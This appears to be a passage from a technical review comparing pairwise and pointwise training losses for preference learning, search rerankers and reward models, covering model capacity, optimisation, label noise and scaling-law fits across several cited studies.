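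Leaving such a pair alone may even be correct. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) points out that the best solution under RLHF can favour the rejected response. When $c$ is 20, β is 1 and three quarters of judges prefer the chosen response, the optimal log-probability ratio is −18.9. DPO usually has only one label for each pair and keeps widening the gap without limit, so the two methods have different targets.

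A smaller β keeps the model less close to the reference model. At a score gap of 20, DPO's gradient weight on the pair is 24% of its initial value if β is 0.1, and 90% if β is 0.01. Tuning β can therefore change how many pairs a model reverses without changing its capacity.

Chen and colleagues tested the pull directly by multiplying $c$ in the DPO loss by a factor between 0 and 2. They used the same model, Pythia 2.8B, and the same training data throughout. At a factor of 0, the model ranks a pair correctly by probability whenever the loss on that pair is at or below 0.69. As models moved away from the reference model, they ranked more pairs correctly, but beyond a certain distance their win rate fell. Since capacity was constant, it cannot explain the change in ranking.

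The reference model is a poor explanation for the gap between pairwise and pointwise losses. ORPO (pairwise) and ASFT (pointwise) both score responses by log-odds, without a reference model, yet ORPO led by 7.4 points on Llama 3.1 8B. These scores also rank responses in the same order as the responses' length-normalized probabilities do.

### Difficulty of optimisation

Training may fail to find a good ranking even when the model is able to represent one. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) reports that in Pythia 2.8B, the training loss predicted the win rate on new prompts better than β or other design choices did. Those experiments tested objectives that optimize the win rate directly, as RLHF-style methods do, and did not compare pairwise with pointwise losses.

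The same problem could affect the comparison of eight losses by Gorbatovski and colleagues. They trained their models for one pass over 61,135 UltraFeedback pairs in batches of 128, or about 480 updates. After such short training, even a very large model may rank its training pairs little better than new ones. If pointwise losses only need more updates, a second or third pass would narrow the gap at the same model size.

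Win rates alone cannot show whether a model ranks poorly, because a model can fit its training pairs well and still write bad responses. *Preference learning made easy* describes a prompt with two reasonable responses, A and B, and a terrible one, C, that never appears in the data. Suppose the reference model gives A 60% and B 40%, and training changes the probabilities to 9% for A, 1% for B and 90% for C. With β at 1, the DPO loss on the pair falls from 0.69 to 0.15 and the model correctly ranks A above B, but it now usually writes C.

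### Label noise and near-ties

Some pairs have no right order to learn. *DPL* (Nath, Volozin and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 rated the two responses about equally in roughly 17% of UltraFeedback pairs. If the labels on those pairs were coin flips and all the others were correct, no model could match more than 91.5% of the labels on new pairs, on average, though it could still memorize every label in the training set.

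Nath and colleagues argue that weak preferences can cause underfitting, by which they mean a failure to match people's true preferences. They attribute this partly to too much capacity rather than too little, because a language model has more parameters than the dataset has pairs and can fit accidental labels too closely. Their method, DPL, drops the comparison for near-ties. If both responses are good, it only raises the chosen one, and if both are poor, it only lowers the rejected one.

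Swapped labels harm training with both pairwise and pointwise losses, and the shape of the loss probably matters more than which of the two types it is. APO-Zero, like KTO, has a small gradient on pairs whose labels strongly contradict the model, whereas the logistic losses have their largest gradients on those pairs. If label noise were the main problem, APO-Zero should do well. On Arena-Hard with Llama 3.1 8B, it scored highest of the four pointwise losses (17.3%, against 13.5% for ASFT), but all the pairwise losses, including three logistic ones, scored at least 19.0%. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap between pairwise and pointwise losses.

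One way to test for noise is to give suspect labels less weight and keep the model the same. An improvement would suggest that label noise contributed to the poor ranking, provided that the test labels are clean. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does this in simulations with a linear model, correcting only the comparisons that the model contradicts. Its method estimated preferences more accurately than the others tested when 20% or 30% of labels were flipped. With clean labels, its error was 0.178, compared with 0.162 for DPO and 0.445 for rDPO, a method that always assumes some noise.

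Even with correct labels, a small model can learn a poor ranking if some comparisons are much more common than others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses worth 1, 2 and 0 and a model with a single parameter $\theta$. The model gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so no value of $\theta$ ranks all three correctly.

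| Comparisons in the data | Probabilities after DPO | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of each kind | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |
| 50 between responses 1 and 3, and 5 of each other kind | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.895 |

DPO makes the best response the most probable when the data is balanced, but the least probable when it is unbalanced. The average reward in the unbalanced case is below the 1.0 expected from random choice. The model still orders the responses correctly in 50 of the 60 comparisons, which is the most it can get right if the better response won each time. Capacity and data together cause this failure, which occurs under a pairwise loss.

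### Gradients that shrink on easy pairs

Gorbatovski and colleagues say that pointwise losses keep optimizing pairs that are already easy, using capacity that harder pairs need. This claim combines two separate issues, model capacity and how a loss divides its gradient among pairs.

Suppose a batch contains 99 easy pairs, in which the chosen response scores 3 and the rejected one −3, and one misranked pair, in which the chosen response scores −1 and the rejected one 1. With β at 1, the pairwise logistic loss gives each score a gradient of magnitude 0.0025 in the easy pairs and 0.88 in the misranked pair, so the misranked pair accounts for 78% of the total gradient magnitude. Under binary cross-entropy, the magnitudes are 0.047 and 0.73, and the misranked pair accounts for 13%. Prompt offsets don't cause this difference, because both scores in every pair are equally far from zero.

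Doubling β for binary cross-entropy gives the misranked pair a 78% share again. Since Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned β for every loss, unequal shares at one value of β are unlikely to explain the remaining gap. The push also shrinks little at 0.003, DPO's best β on Llama 3.1 8B, where a pair with a log-ratio gap of 100 still gets 85% of its initial push.

It is also unclear whether giving hard pairs more weight helps. *FocalPO* (2025) cites Chen and colleagues as evidence that DPO emphasizes pairs it cannot correct, and proposes concentrating on correctly ranked pairs instead. It also notes that SimPO's margin reduces the emphasis on misranked pairs. Without a margin, a pair with a scaled gap of −2 gets 7.4 times the weight of a pair with a gap of 2, and with a margin of 2 it gets about twice the weight. If *FocalPO* is right, a pointwise loss that keeps training on easy pairs may lose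 little by doing so.

Reweighting the pairs would separate the effect of how the gradient is divided from the effect of capacity. A researcher could give each pair the same weight under both losses and leave the model unchanged. If the model then ranked as well with the pointwise loss as with the pairwise one, the division of the gradient caused the earlier poor ranking.

### Telling underfitting from poor generalisation

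Underfitting is a failure to fit the training set, so low accuracy on new pairs does not establish it by itself. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, measured accuracy on both training and new pairs. They trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, using the Bradley-Terry loss and five passes through the data. One version of each model computed the score by applying a linear layer to the final hidden state, and the other used DPO's log-ratio.

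| Score | Ranking accuracy on training pairs | On new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | above 99% | 75.2% |
| Log-ratio | above 99% | 64.6% |

Both versions fitted the training pairs almost perfectly, so the 10.6-point difference on new pairs reflects generalisation. Razin and colleagues attribute it to the log-ratio's dependence on exact wording. Raising the probability of one wording can lower the probability of another with the same meaning. In a simpler experiment, models learned to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Both versions ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases of those answers, the linear layer was still always correct, while the log-ratio was correct only about 2% of the time. On Llama 3.1 8B, removing the reference model from the score did not eliminate the difference between the two versions.

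These results show that even small language models have enough capacity to order 2,000 pairs, but not that they have enough to order 61,135 pairs or to fit the common threshold that a pointwise loss requires. Razin and colleagues also trained a version that scores one answer at a time by the probability of "Yes". It ranked 71.4% of new pairs correctly, but its loss, prompt and score all differed from those of the linear version, so the result is little evidence of how the loss affects ranking.

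None of the language model comparisons discussed so far appears to report ranking accuracy on the training pairs under both a pairwise and a pointwise loss. Chen and colleagues measured it only for DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues report ranking accuracy only for their small networks, on test pairs. For their language models, they computed ICC₁ on the training pairs, which requires a score for every response, so they could have calculated ranking accuracy from the same scores.

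A direct test would be to train the same model on the same pairs with each loss, tune both, and measure how well the scores rank the items in the training pairs and in new pairs.

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The pointwise loss ranks fewer training pairs correctly, and more passes or other learning rates fix it | optimisation |
| The pointwise loss ranks fewer training pairs correctly, and only a larger model fixes it | capacity |
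| Both losses rank the training pairs equally well, but the pointwise loss does worse on new pairs | generalisation |
| Both losses rank all pairs equally well, but the models' text differs in quality | probability moved to responses outside the data |

A larger model is often easier to train as well, so comparing model sizes may not separate the effects of capacity and optimisation. To help separate them, a researcher could take a model that the pairwise loss has trained to rank the pairs correctly and continue training it with the pointwise loss. If the ranking got worse at every learning rate as the pointwise loss fell, training would be sacrificing correct order to reach a common threshold, as the capacity argument predicts. If the ranking stayed intact while the pointwise loss fell as low as it does from the usual starting point, the model had enough capacity for both, and ordinary pointwise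 training had failed to find that solution.

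## Search rerankers and reward models at different sizes

Search rerankers provide the most direct test of whether the gap between pairwise and pointwise losses closes as models grow. In rerankers with 17 million to 1 billion parameters, a pairwise loss did better at every size, but its lead shrank from about 9 points to 2 as the models grew. Almost all of the narrowing happened below 150 million parameters, and two forecasts from the same data differ for models above 1 billion. Reward models for chat assistants are usually much larger, and at 70 billion parameters a pointwise loss has matched a pairwise one.

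A reranker is the second stage of a search engine. A fast first stage collects perhaps 100 passages that might answer a query, and the reranker scores each passage by processing it together with the query. The query corresponds to the prompt and the passages to the responses, so a prompt offset is a difference in average score between queries. Unlike the log-ratios of a language model, the scores for a query can all rise or fall together, because each score is a plain number from an added output layer.

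### Six sizes and three losses

In *Scaling Laws for Cross-Encoder Reranking*, Seetharaman, Zamani and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six Ettin models of different sizes on 100,000 queries from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries with passages marked as relevant. They trained each size with each of three losses. The pointwise loss was binary cross-entropy on single passages. The pairwise loss, RankNet, has the same formula as the Bradley-Terry loss, with a relevant passage as the chosen response and an irrelevant one as the rejected response. The listwise loss, ListNet, turns the scores of all the passages for a query into probabilities that sum to 1, and falls as the relevant passage's probability rises. Adding the same number to every score for a query doesn't change these probabilities, so the listwise loss, like the pairwise loss, is unaffected by the prompt offset.

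The main measure is NDCG@10, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain over the top ten results. With $\text{rel}_i$ equal to 1 if the passage at rank $i$ is relevant and 0 otherwise,

$$\text{DCG@10} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{\text{rel}_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

and NDCG@10 is this sum divided by the highest value that any ordering could give. For a query with one relevant passage, the score is 1 if that passage comes first, 0.63 if it comes second, 0.5 if it comes third, 0.29 if it comes tenth and 0 if it comes any lower. The models reranked 100 passages that BM25, a keyword-matching method, had retrieved for each query. If the relevant passage is not among them, the query scores 0 whatever the reranker does.

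In the table, leads are in points of 0.01.

| Parameters | Pointwise | Pairwise | Listwise | Pairwise lead over pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17M | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 8.8 |
| 32M | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 4.2 |
| 68M | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 3.6 |
| 150M | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 2.3 |
| 400M | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.365 | 2.1 |
| 1B | 0.358 | 0.378 | 0.373 | 2.0 |

Only the last two rows of the table are measured scores. For the four smaller sizes, the table uses the midpoints of 95% intervals for the final scores, which Seetharaman and colleagues forecast from earlier checkpoints of the same run. At 400M and 1B, using midpoints gives leads within 0.2 points of the measured ones. The forecasts for the smaller models missed the actual scores by 0.7 to 2.3 points on average, so each of those leads is rough, but errors of that size cannot explain a drop from almost 9 points to 2.

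The researchers describe the pairwise lead at 1B as 4 to 5 points, but in their results table it is 2.0 on NDCG@10 and 1.9 on mean average precision, another measure of ranking quality.

The pairwise loss helped the smallest model most, which is the opposite of what the February 2025 account of Gorbatovski and colleagues would predict. The gap between the losses also shrinks in relative terms, from 48% at 17M to 6% at 1B, so it is not simply proportional to the scores. Their later ICML account explains the shrinking, but it also predicts a small gap for very weak models and no gap for strong ones. Here the weakest model has the largest gap, and the gap barely changes between 150M and 1B.

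### Doubts about the cause of the gap

The listwise results make it harder to attribute the pointwise loss's poor performance to prompt offsets. If the pointwise loss did badly because it had to remove offsets, both of the other losses should have done better, but at 68M and 150M the listwise loss only matched it. Measured Recall@10, which is how often relevant passages reach the top ten, shows the same pattern. At the end of training, the 68M model scored 0.524 with the pairwise loss, 0.489 with the listwise loss and 0.483 with the pointwise loss. Most of the pairwise lead at that size must therefore come from something other than the offset, unless a separate problem held back the listwise loss. In the larger models, the listwise loss beat the pointwise one, by 1.3 points at 400M and 1.6 at 1B.

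Seetharaman and colleagues used one learning rate for every loss and every model size, which may well have put one of the losses at a disadvantage. RankNet compares the relevant passage with each irrelevant one separately, while ListNet compares it with all of them at once, so their gradients can differ considerably in magnitude. Tuning greatly narrowed the gap between ORPO and ASFT, and it could matter here too.

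The batches also differed. A pointwise batch had 128 single passages, which could be for 128 different queries. A pairwise or listwise batch had 16 queries, each with one relevant passage and ten irrelevant ones, for a total of 160 comparisons, so every update used several passages for the same query. A cleaner test would use the same batches for all three losses.

Limited training may also explain part of the gap, since all the models made only one pass through the data. The researchers compared the fully trained 68M model with an earlier checkpoint of the 400M model, chosen so that parameters times training steps was equal for both. The smaller model had the higher NDCG@10 under both the pairwise and the pointwise loss, so at that budget extra training improved ranking more than extra capacity did.

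Seetharaman and colleagues also report contrastive entropy, the negative log-probability of the relevant passage after a softmax over the scores of that passage and a sample of irrelevant ones. Under the pairwise loss, it rose from about 2.2 at 150M to 2.8 at 400M, then fell to 2.1 at 1B, and they conclude that pairwise training conflicts with calibration in larger models. But contrastive entropy depends on how widely the scores are spread and doesn't change when all the scores for a query shift together, so it cannot detect prompt offsets. The pairwise figures are also lower, and therefore better, than the pointwise figure at 1B, which is close to 4.

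### Two fits with different ceilings

Seetharaman and colleagues fitted curves to the models of up to 150M parameters and used them to forecast the two larger ones. The simpler curve depends only on the number of parameters $N$:

$$\text{NDCG@10} = a - b\,N^{-c}$$

As $N$ grows, the score approaches the ceiling $a$. The other curve also includes the number of training steps $S$:

$$\text{NDCG@10} = a - b\,N^{-\alpha} - c\,S^{-\beta}$$

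The score reaches this second ceiling only if the model and the amount of training both grow without limit.

| | Pointwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of the size-only fit | 0.347 | 0.366 |
| Measured score at 1B | 0.358 | 0.378 |
| Ceiling of the joint fit | 0.744 | 0.467 |
| Joint exponent for size, $\alpha$ | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| Joint exponent for training steps, $\beta$ | 0.155 | 0.430 |

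The size-only fit predicts that the pairwise loss will stay 1.9 points ahead however large the models get, while the joint fit predicts that the pointwise loss will eventually overtake it and end up far ahead. Neither fit's ceilings are reliable. The size-only ceilings are too low, because the measured scores had already passed both of them at 400M. The joint fit overestimated the pointwise score by 2.2 points at both 400M and 1B, while its errors for the pairwise loss were 0.8 and 0.4 points.

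The size-only fit matched the measured gap between the pairwise and pointwise losses much better than the joint fit did. It implied a pairwise lead of about 2.3 points at 400M and 2.1 at 1B, close to the measured 2.1 and 2.0, while the joint fit implied 0.7 and 0.2. According to the joint fit, 12% more training would let the pointwise model match the pairwise model at 1B, but the actual pointwise model was still 2 points behind.

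The high pointwise ceiling comes from the small exponent for training steps. When $\beta$ is small, $S^{-\beta}$ is roughly $1 - \beta \log S$ over a limited range, and the curve is then almost a straight line in $\log S$:

$$a - c\,S^{-\beta} \approx (a - c) + c\beta \log S$$

Height and slope determine a straight line, so the data determine $a - c$ and $c\beta$ but constrain $a$ only weakly. A higher ceiling $a$ with a larger $c$ and a smaller $\beta$ fits almost equally well.

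For the 1B model, the joint pointwise curve is close to $0.744 - 0.365\,s^{-0.155}$, where $s$ is the share of the pass completed. The curve $0.55 - 0.174\,s^{-0.279}$ has a much lower ceiling but stays within about 0.3 points of it between $s = 0.1$ and $s = 1$. The joint fit's average error on held-out pointwise scores was 2.1 points, so the two curves cannot be distinguished using scores from a single pass. The formula also doesn't account for queries where BM25 missed the relevant passage, and those misses limited every reranker's score.

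Even if the ceiling of 0.744 is right, it is little evidence for Seetharaman and colleagues' view that a pointwise model can reach it only by growing much larger. With an exponent of 1.14, the size term shrinks by a factor of nearly 9 between 150M and 1B, so little of it is left at 1B. Most of the remaining distance to the ceiling comes from the term for training steps, and halving that term would take about 87 times as much training. The researchers' rule for dividing a computing budget, derived from the same fit, also favours training over size most strongly for the pointwise loss.

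### Different gaps at the same size

Morand, Vast and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Encoder-only Cross-Encoders*, trained nine rerankers with six losses and three random seeds each. Four of the nine were Ettin models of between 17M and 150M parameters. The losses included binary cross-entropy and a pairwise hinge loss,

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - (r_w - r_l)\big)$$

which falls until the relevant passage leads by 1 and is zero from then on. Both losses used the same randomly drawn triplets of a query, a relevant passage and an irrelevant one. This removes the difference in batches that complicates the results of Seetharaman and colleagues. The 400M Ettin model also appears in the study, but only with two of the other losses.

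The table shows the hinge loss's lead in points of NDCG@10. The models trained on MS MARCO, and the other three benchmarks test them on unfamiliar kinds of text.

| Model | MS MARCO | BEIR | LoTTE | Robust04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ettin 17M | 8.2 | 7.2 | 7.7 | 9.7 |
| Ettin 32M | 7.3 | 11.0 | 12.3 | 17.3 |
| Ettin 68M | 4.8 | 8.6 | 7.7 | 14.3 |
| Ettin 150M | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 13.9 |
| MiniLM 33M | 0.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
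| BERT 110M | 1.0 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| ELECTRA 110M | 0.9 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 7.4 |
| RoBERTa 125M | 1.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| DeBERTaV3 184M | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

The pairwise loss outperformed the pointwise loss in every comparison, and on MS MARCO its lead shrank steadily as the Ettin models grew. This agrees with the trend Seetharaman and colleagues found, although they used different batches, a different first-stage retriever and a different pairwise loss.

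The gap between the hinge and pointwise losses is 0.9 points for MiniLM, which has 33 million parameters, and 7.3 for the Ettin model with 32 million. The number of parameters therefore cannot explain most of the gap at that size. MiniLM's pretraining may have made the task easier, so that it needed less capacity. Ettin 68M and BERT allow a rough check of this explanation. When Morand and colleagues trained them with InfoNCE, a listwise loss, on harder irrelevant passages, they reached almost the same score on MS MARCO (0.466 and 0.465). The two models can evidently rank about equally well, yet their gaps are 4.8 points for Ettin and 1.0 for BERT.

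The learning rates may account for some of this. Morand and colleagues chose them by training MiniLM and BERT with binary cross-entropy, then used MiniLM's rate for the three smallest Ettin models and BERT's for the larger ones. This should have favoured the pointwise loss, especially on MiniLM and BERT. Tuning does not explain everything, because ELECTRA, RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3 also have small gaps on MS MARCO, though their learning rates were not tuned. Ettin models seem unusually hard to train with a pointwise loss, at least at these settings. Seetharaman and colleagues used only Ettin models, so the steep decline they found in the gap may not carry over to other families.

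On BEIR and LoTTE, the lead among the Ettin models rises from 17M to 32M and then falls, as the ICML account predicts. On Robust04, a collection of older and longer news articles, the lead hardly falls after 68M and is still 13.9 points at 150M. A lead that shrinks on MS MARCO but stays large on Robust04 is more likely to come from generalisation than from underfitting.

Two features of the experiment make it hard to attribute the results to pairing alone. Besides comparing passages, the hinge loss differs from cross-entropy by ignoring every pair that already has a large enough margin. The results also depend on the choice of irrelevant passages. In a follow-up with three of the models, Morand and colleagues used the hinge loss with irrelevant passages that were harder to distinguish from relevant ones. The hinge loss then matched or beat two methods that learn from a large language model's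 rankings, and they concluded that the irrelevant passages matter at least as much as the loss.

Their study also included MarginMSE, the difference regression that Lee and colleagues analysed, which trains a model to match the difference between two scores from a stronger reranker. MarginMSE had the second-best average rank of the six losses, and binary cross-entropy had the worst. Training a model to match the same scores one at a time would show whether MarginMSE's advantage comes from taking differences or from the stronger reranker's scores.

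### Ratings and comparisons at 70B

Reward models can also learn from absolute labels or from comparisons. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes three standard losses: binary cross-entropy for labels such as correct or incorrect, the Bradley-Terry loss for preferences, and squared error for numerical ratings. Correctness means the same thing from one mathematics problem to another, so learning a common threshold is part of the task. A preference between two poems doesn't require such a threshold, so a loss that imposes one adds to what the model must learn.

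These losses are hard to compare fairly because they normally need different data. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both kinds for the same prompts and responses. Annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and other qualities, then said which of the two they preferred and how strongly. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on these judgements and measured ranking accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 test pairs.

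| Training | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Bradley-Terry, direction of preference only | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7% |
| Regression, then weighted Bradley-Terry | 93.7% |

Plain Bradley-Terry training was 1.5 points behind regression, but it used less information, because it ignored how strongly the annotators preferred one response. The weighted version multiplies the loss by the strength $m$, which is 1, 2 or 3:

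$$-m \log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

This nearly closed the gap, and the remaining 0.3 points are within the benchmark's statistical error. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between ratings and preferences matters little if the loss makes full use of the annotations.

The ICML account predicts that a pointwise loss will match a pairwise one when the model has ample capacity, and the two did match at 70B. But nobody ran the same comparison on a smaller model with this dataset, so the result is equally consistent with no gap at any size. The ratings also make the pointwise task easier than in most preference learning. An annotator who gives two good responses a 4 and a 3 has placed both on a common scale, whereas a preference label makes the second a negative example.

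The best model started with regression and continued with weighted Bradley-Terry training, and it beat regression alone by 0.7 points. The annotators often preferred one of two responses that they had given the same rating, so the second stage trained on information that the ratings lacked. Extrapolating from the regression model's weights through the final model's weights then raised accuracy to 94.1%.

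A pointwise model uses some of its capacity to put scores on a common scale, which has a practical benefit even when it does not improve the ranking. Regression scores usually stay between 0 and 4 and keep the meaning of the annotators' scale, so a developer can discard every training example that scores below 3. After Bradley-Terry training and extrapolation, the best model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, and they are useful only for comparing responses to the same prompt.

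### Classification on frozen embeddings

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) compared the Bradley-Terry loss with classification of single responses in more than 12,000 runs, covering six language models, two datasets, six levels of label noise and four amounts of data. The reward models were lightweight and took as input a fixed embedding, a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent the prompt and response. The classifiers learned to predict whether a response had won its comparison, and their log-odds served as the reward.

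Sun and colleagues argue that the Bradley-Terry model is unnecessary because a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. The classification loss is an upper bound on the ordering error, for much the same reason that ASFT is an upper bound on ORPO. They report that classification worked well as an alternative and was generally better than Bradley-Terry training in additional tests on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. These results fit poorly with a simple version of the capacity argument, under which a pointwise loss should struggle in a lightweight model. However, the embedding comes from a much larger model and may already contain the information the classifier needs to correct for the prompt.

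The same paper proposes a change in the data that would remove the main advantage of a pairwise loss. Annotators usually compare two responses to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues suggest also comparing responses to different prompts, because such pairs tend to differ more in quality, so annotators should make fewer mistakes. In their model of annotation, same-prompt comparisons are correct 67.5% of the time at a certain level of variation within prompts. If the variance in quality between prompts is three times the variance within them, cross-prompt comparisons are correct 77.8% of the time.

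The prompt offset does not cancel in these comparisons. With two prompts $x_1$ and $x_2$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x_1, y_1) - r(x_2, y_2)\big)$$

and adding a number to every score for $x_1$ changes it. The total score gradient for a single prompt is no longer zero, so the model has to learn a common scale, as it would with a pointwise loss. In the example, three quarters of the variance in the differences comes from the prompts, so the extra accuracy is largely accuracy about which prompt gets better answers. A pairwise loss spares a model from learning the offset only when both responses answer the same prompt.

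### Joint comparison and separate scores

All of these models score each response separately. A joint comparison model takes both responses as input, which changes the task as well as the loss. When a model subtracts one score from the other, swapping the responses always reverses its prediction. A joint comparison model has to learn this symmetry, and may instead favour whichever response comes first.

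Wang and colleagues trained joint comparison models on the same 70B base model and preference data. The best of them, which only had to name the better response, reached 90.0% on RewardBench, 1.5 points below plain Bradley-Terry training. Models that also learned to write out the annotators' reasons scored 88.1% or less. In one experiment, adding a copy of each pair with the responses swapped raised accuracy from 86.8% to 88.1%, which suggests that response order had been affecting the model's choices. Wang and colleagues suspect that joint comparison is harder than learning separate scores with a pairwise loss, because the model must in effect score both responses and then compare the scores itself.

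Larger models do not necessarily make either approach more stable. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,097 items, each with four responses in different styles. For each response, Zhou and Li wrote a prompt that it suits best, in three wordings. They measured how often a model preferred the right response in a pair, and how often it ranked all four responses in the same order for all three wordings. Some language models scored each response separately from 1 to 10, and others ranked the four together.

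| Model | Method | Ranking accuracy | Same order for all wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | separate scores | 43.8% | over 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | separate scores | 52.5% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | separate scores | 58.1% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | joint ranking | 58.2% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | joint ranking | 67.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | joint ranking | 69.8% | 16.3% |
| Skywork reward model, 8B | trained to give separate scores | 70.0% | 58.0% |

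The larger models were more accurate with both methods, but their separate scores were no more consistent than the smaller models'. Zhou and Li conclude that a lack of capacity is not the only cause of these failures. The 8B reward model, trained specifically to score responses, was as accurate as the best joint ranking from a 235B model and far more consistent.

Ties may have distorted the figures for separate scores. A model that gives two responses an 8 gets the pair wrong under Zhou and Li's definition, so the 7B model could score below the 50% expected from guessing. Ties can also make a model look consistent, because one that gives every response an 8 always produces the same ranking. A larger model that breaks more ties could therefore be more accurate but less consistent. For the joint rankings, the researchers shuffled the four responses each time, so any preference for a position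 in the list would count as inconsistency between wordings. Even so, 16.3% is far above the 0.2% expected from random orders.

These prompted models did not learn to judge from a pairwise or a pointwise loss, so RMGAP is not direct evidence of how the losses depend on size. *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, because it trained two kinds of judge at two sizes on the same preference data. One was a Bradley-Terry reward model, and the other scored one response at a time after writing out criteria and an assessment.

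| Benchmark | Bradley-Terry, 8B | Written judge, 8B | Bradley-Terry, 14B | Written judge, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.3% | 84.3% | 89.9% | 87.2% |
| RM-Bench | 70.3% | 78.7% | 70.9% | 80.3% |

The Bradley-Terry model led on one benchmark and the written judge on the other, and both leads grew slightly with size. The difference has little to do with pairwise and pointwise losses, because the written judge also learned from comparisons. During reinforcement learning, it was rewarded for a score only if that score was on the correct side of the other response's average. The two judges differ mainly in whether they reason before scoring, and neither reads both responses at once. No published study appears to have trained a judge that scores responses separately and one that compares two responses together on the same data at two sizes.

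Training a scoring judge on comparisons can also push its scores towards the ends of its scale. Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, first taught a judge of generated images to give calibrated scores, then trained it further with a reward based on the Bradley-Terry formula. The scores of preferred images kept rising and those of the others kept falling, because a wider gap always earned more reward, even when the order was already right. The researchers replaced this with a reward that stops growing once a score differs from the other image's average score by a set margin, which let the judge learn from comparisons without being pushed to extremes.
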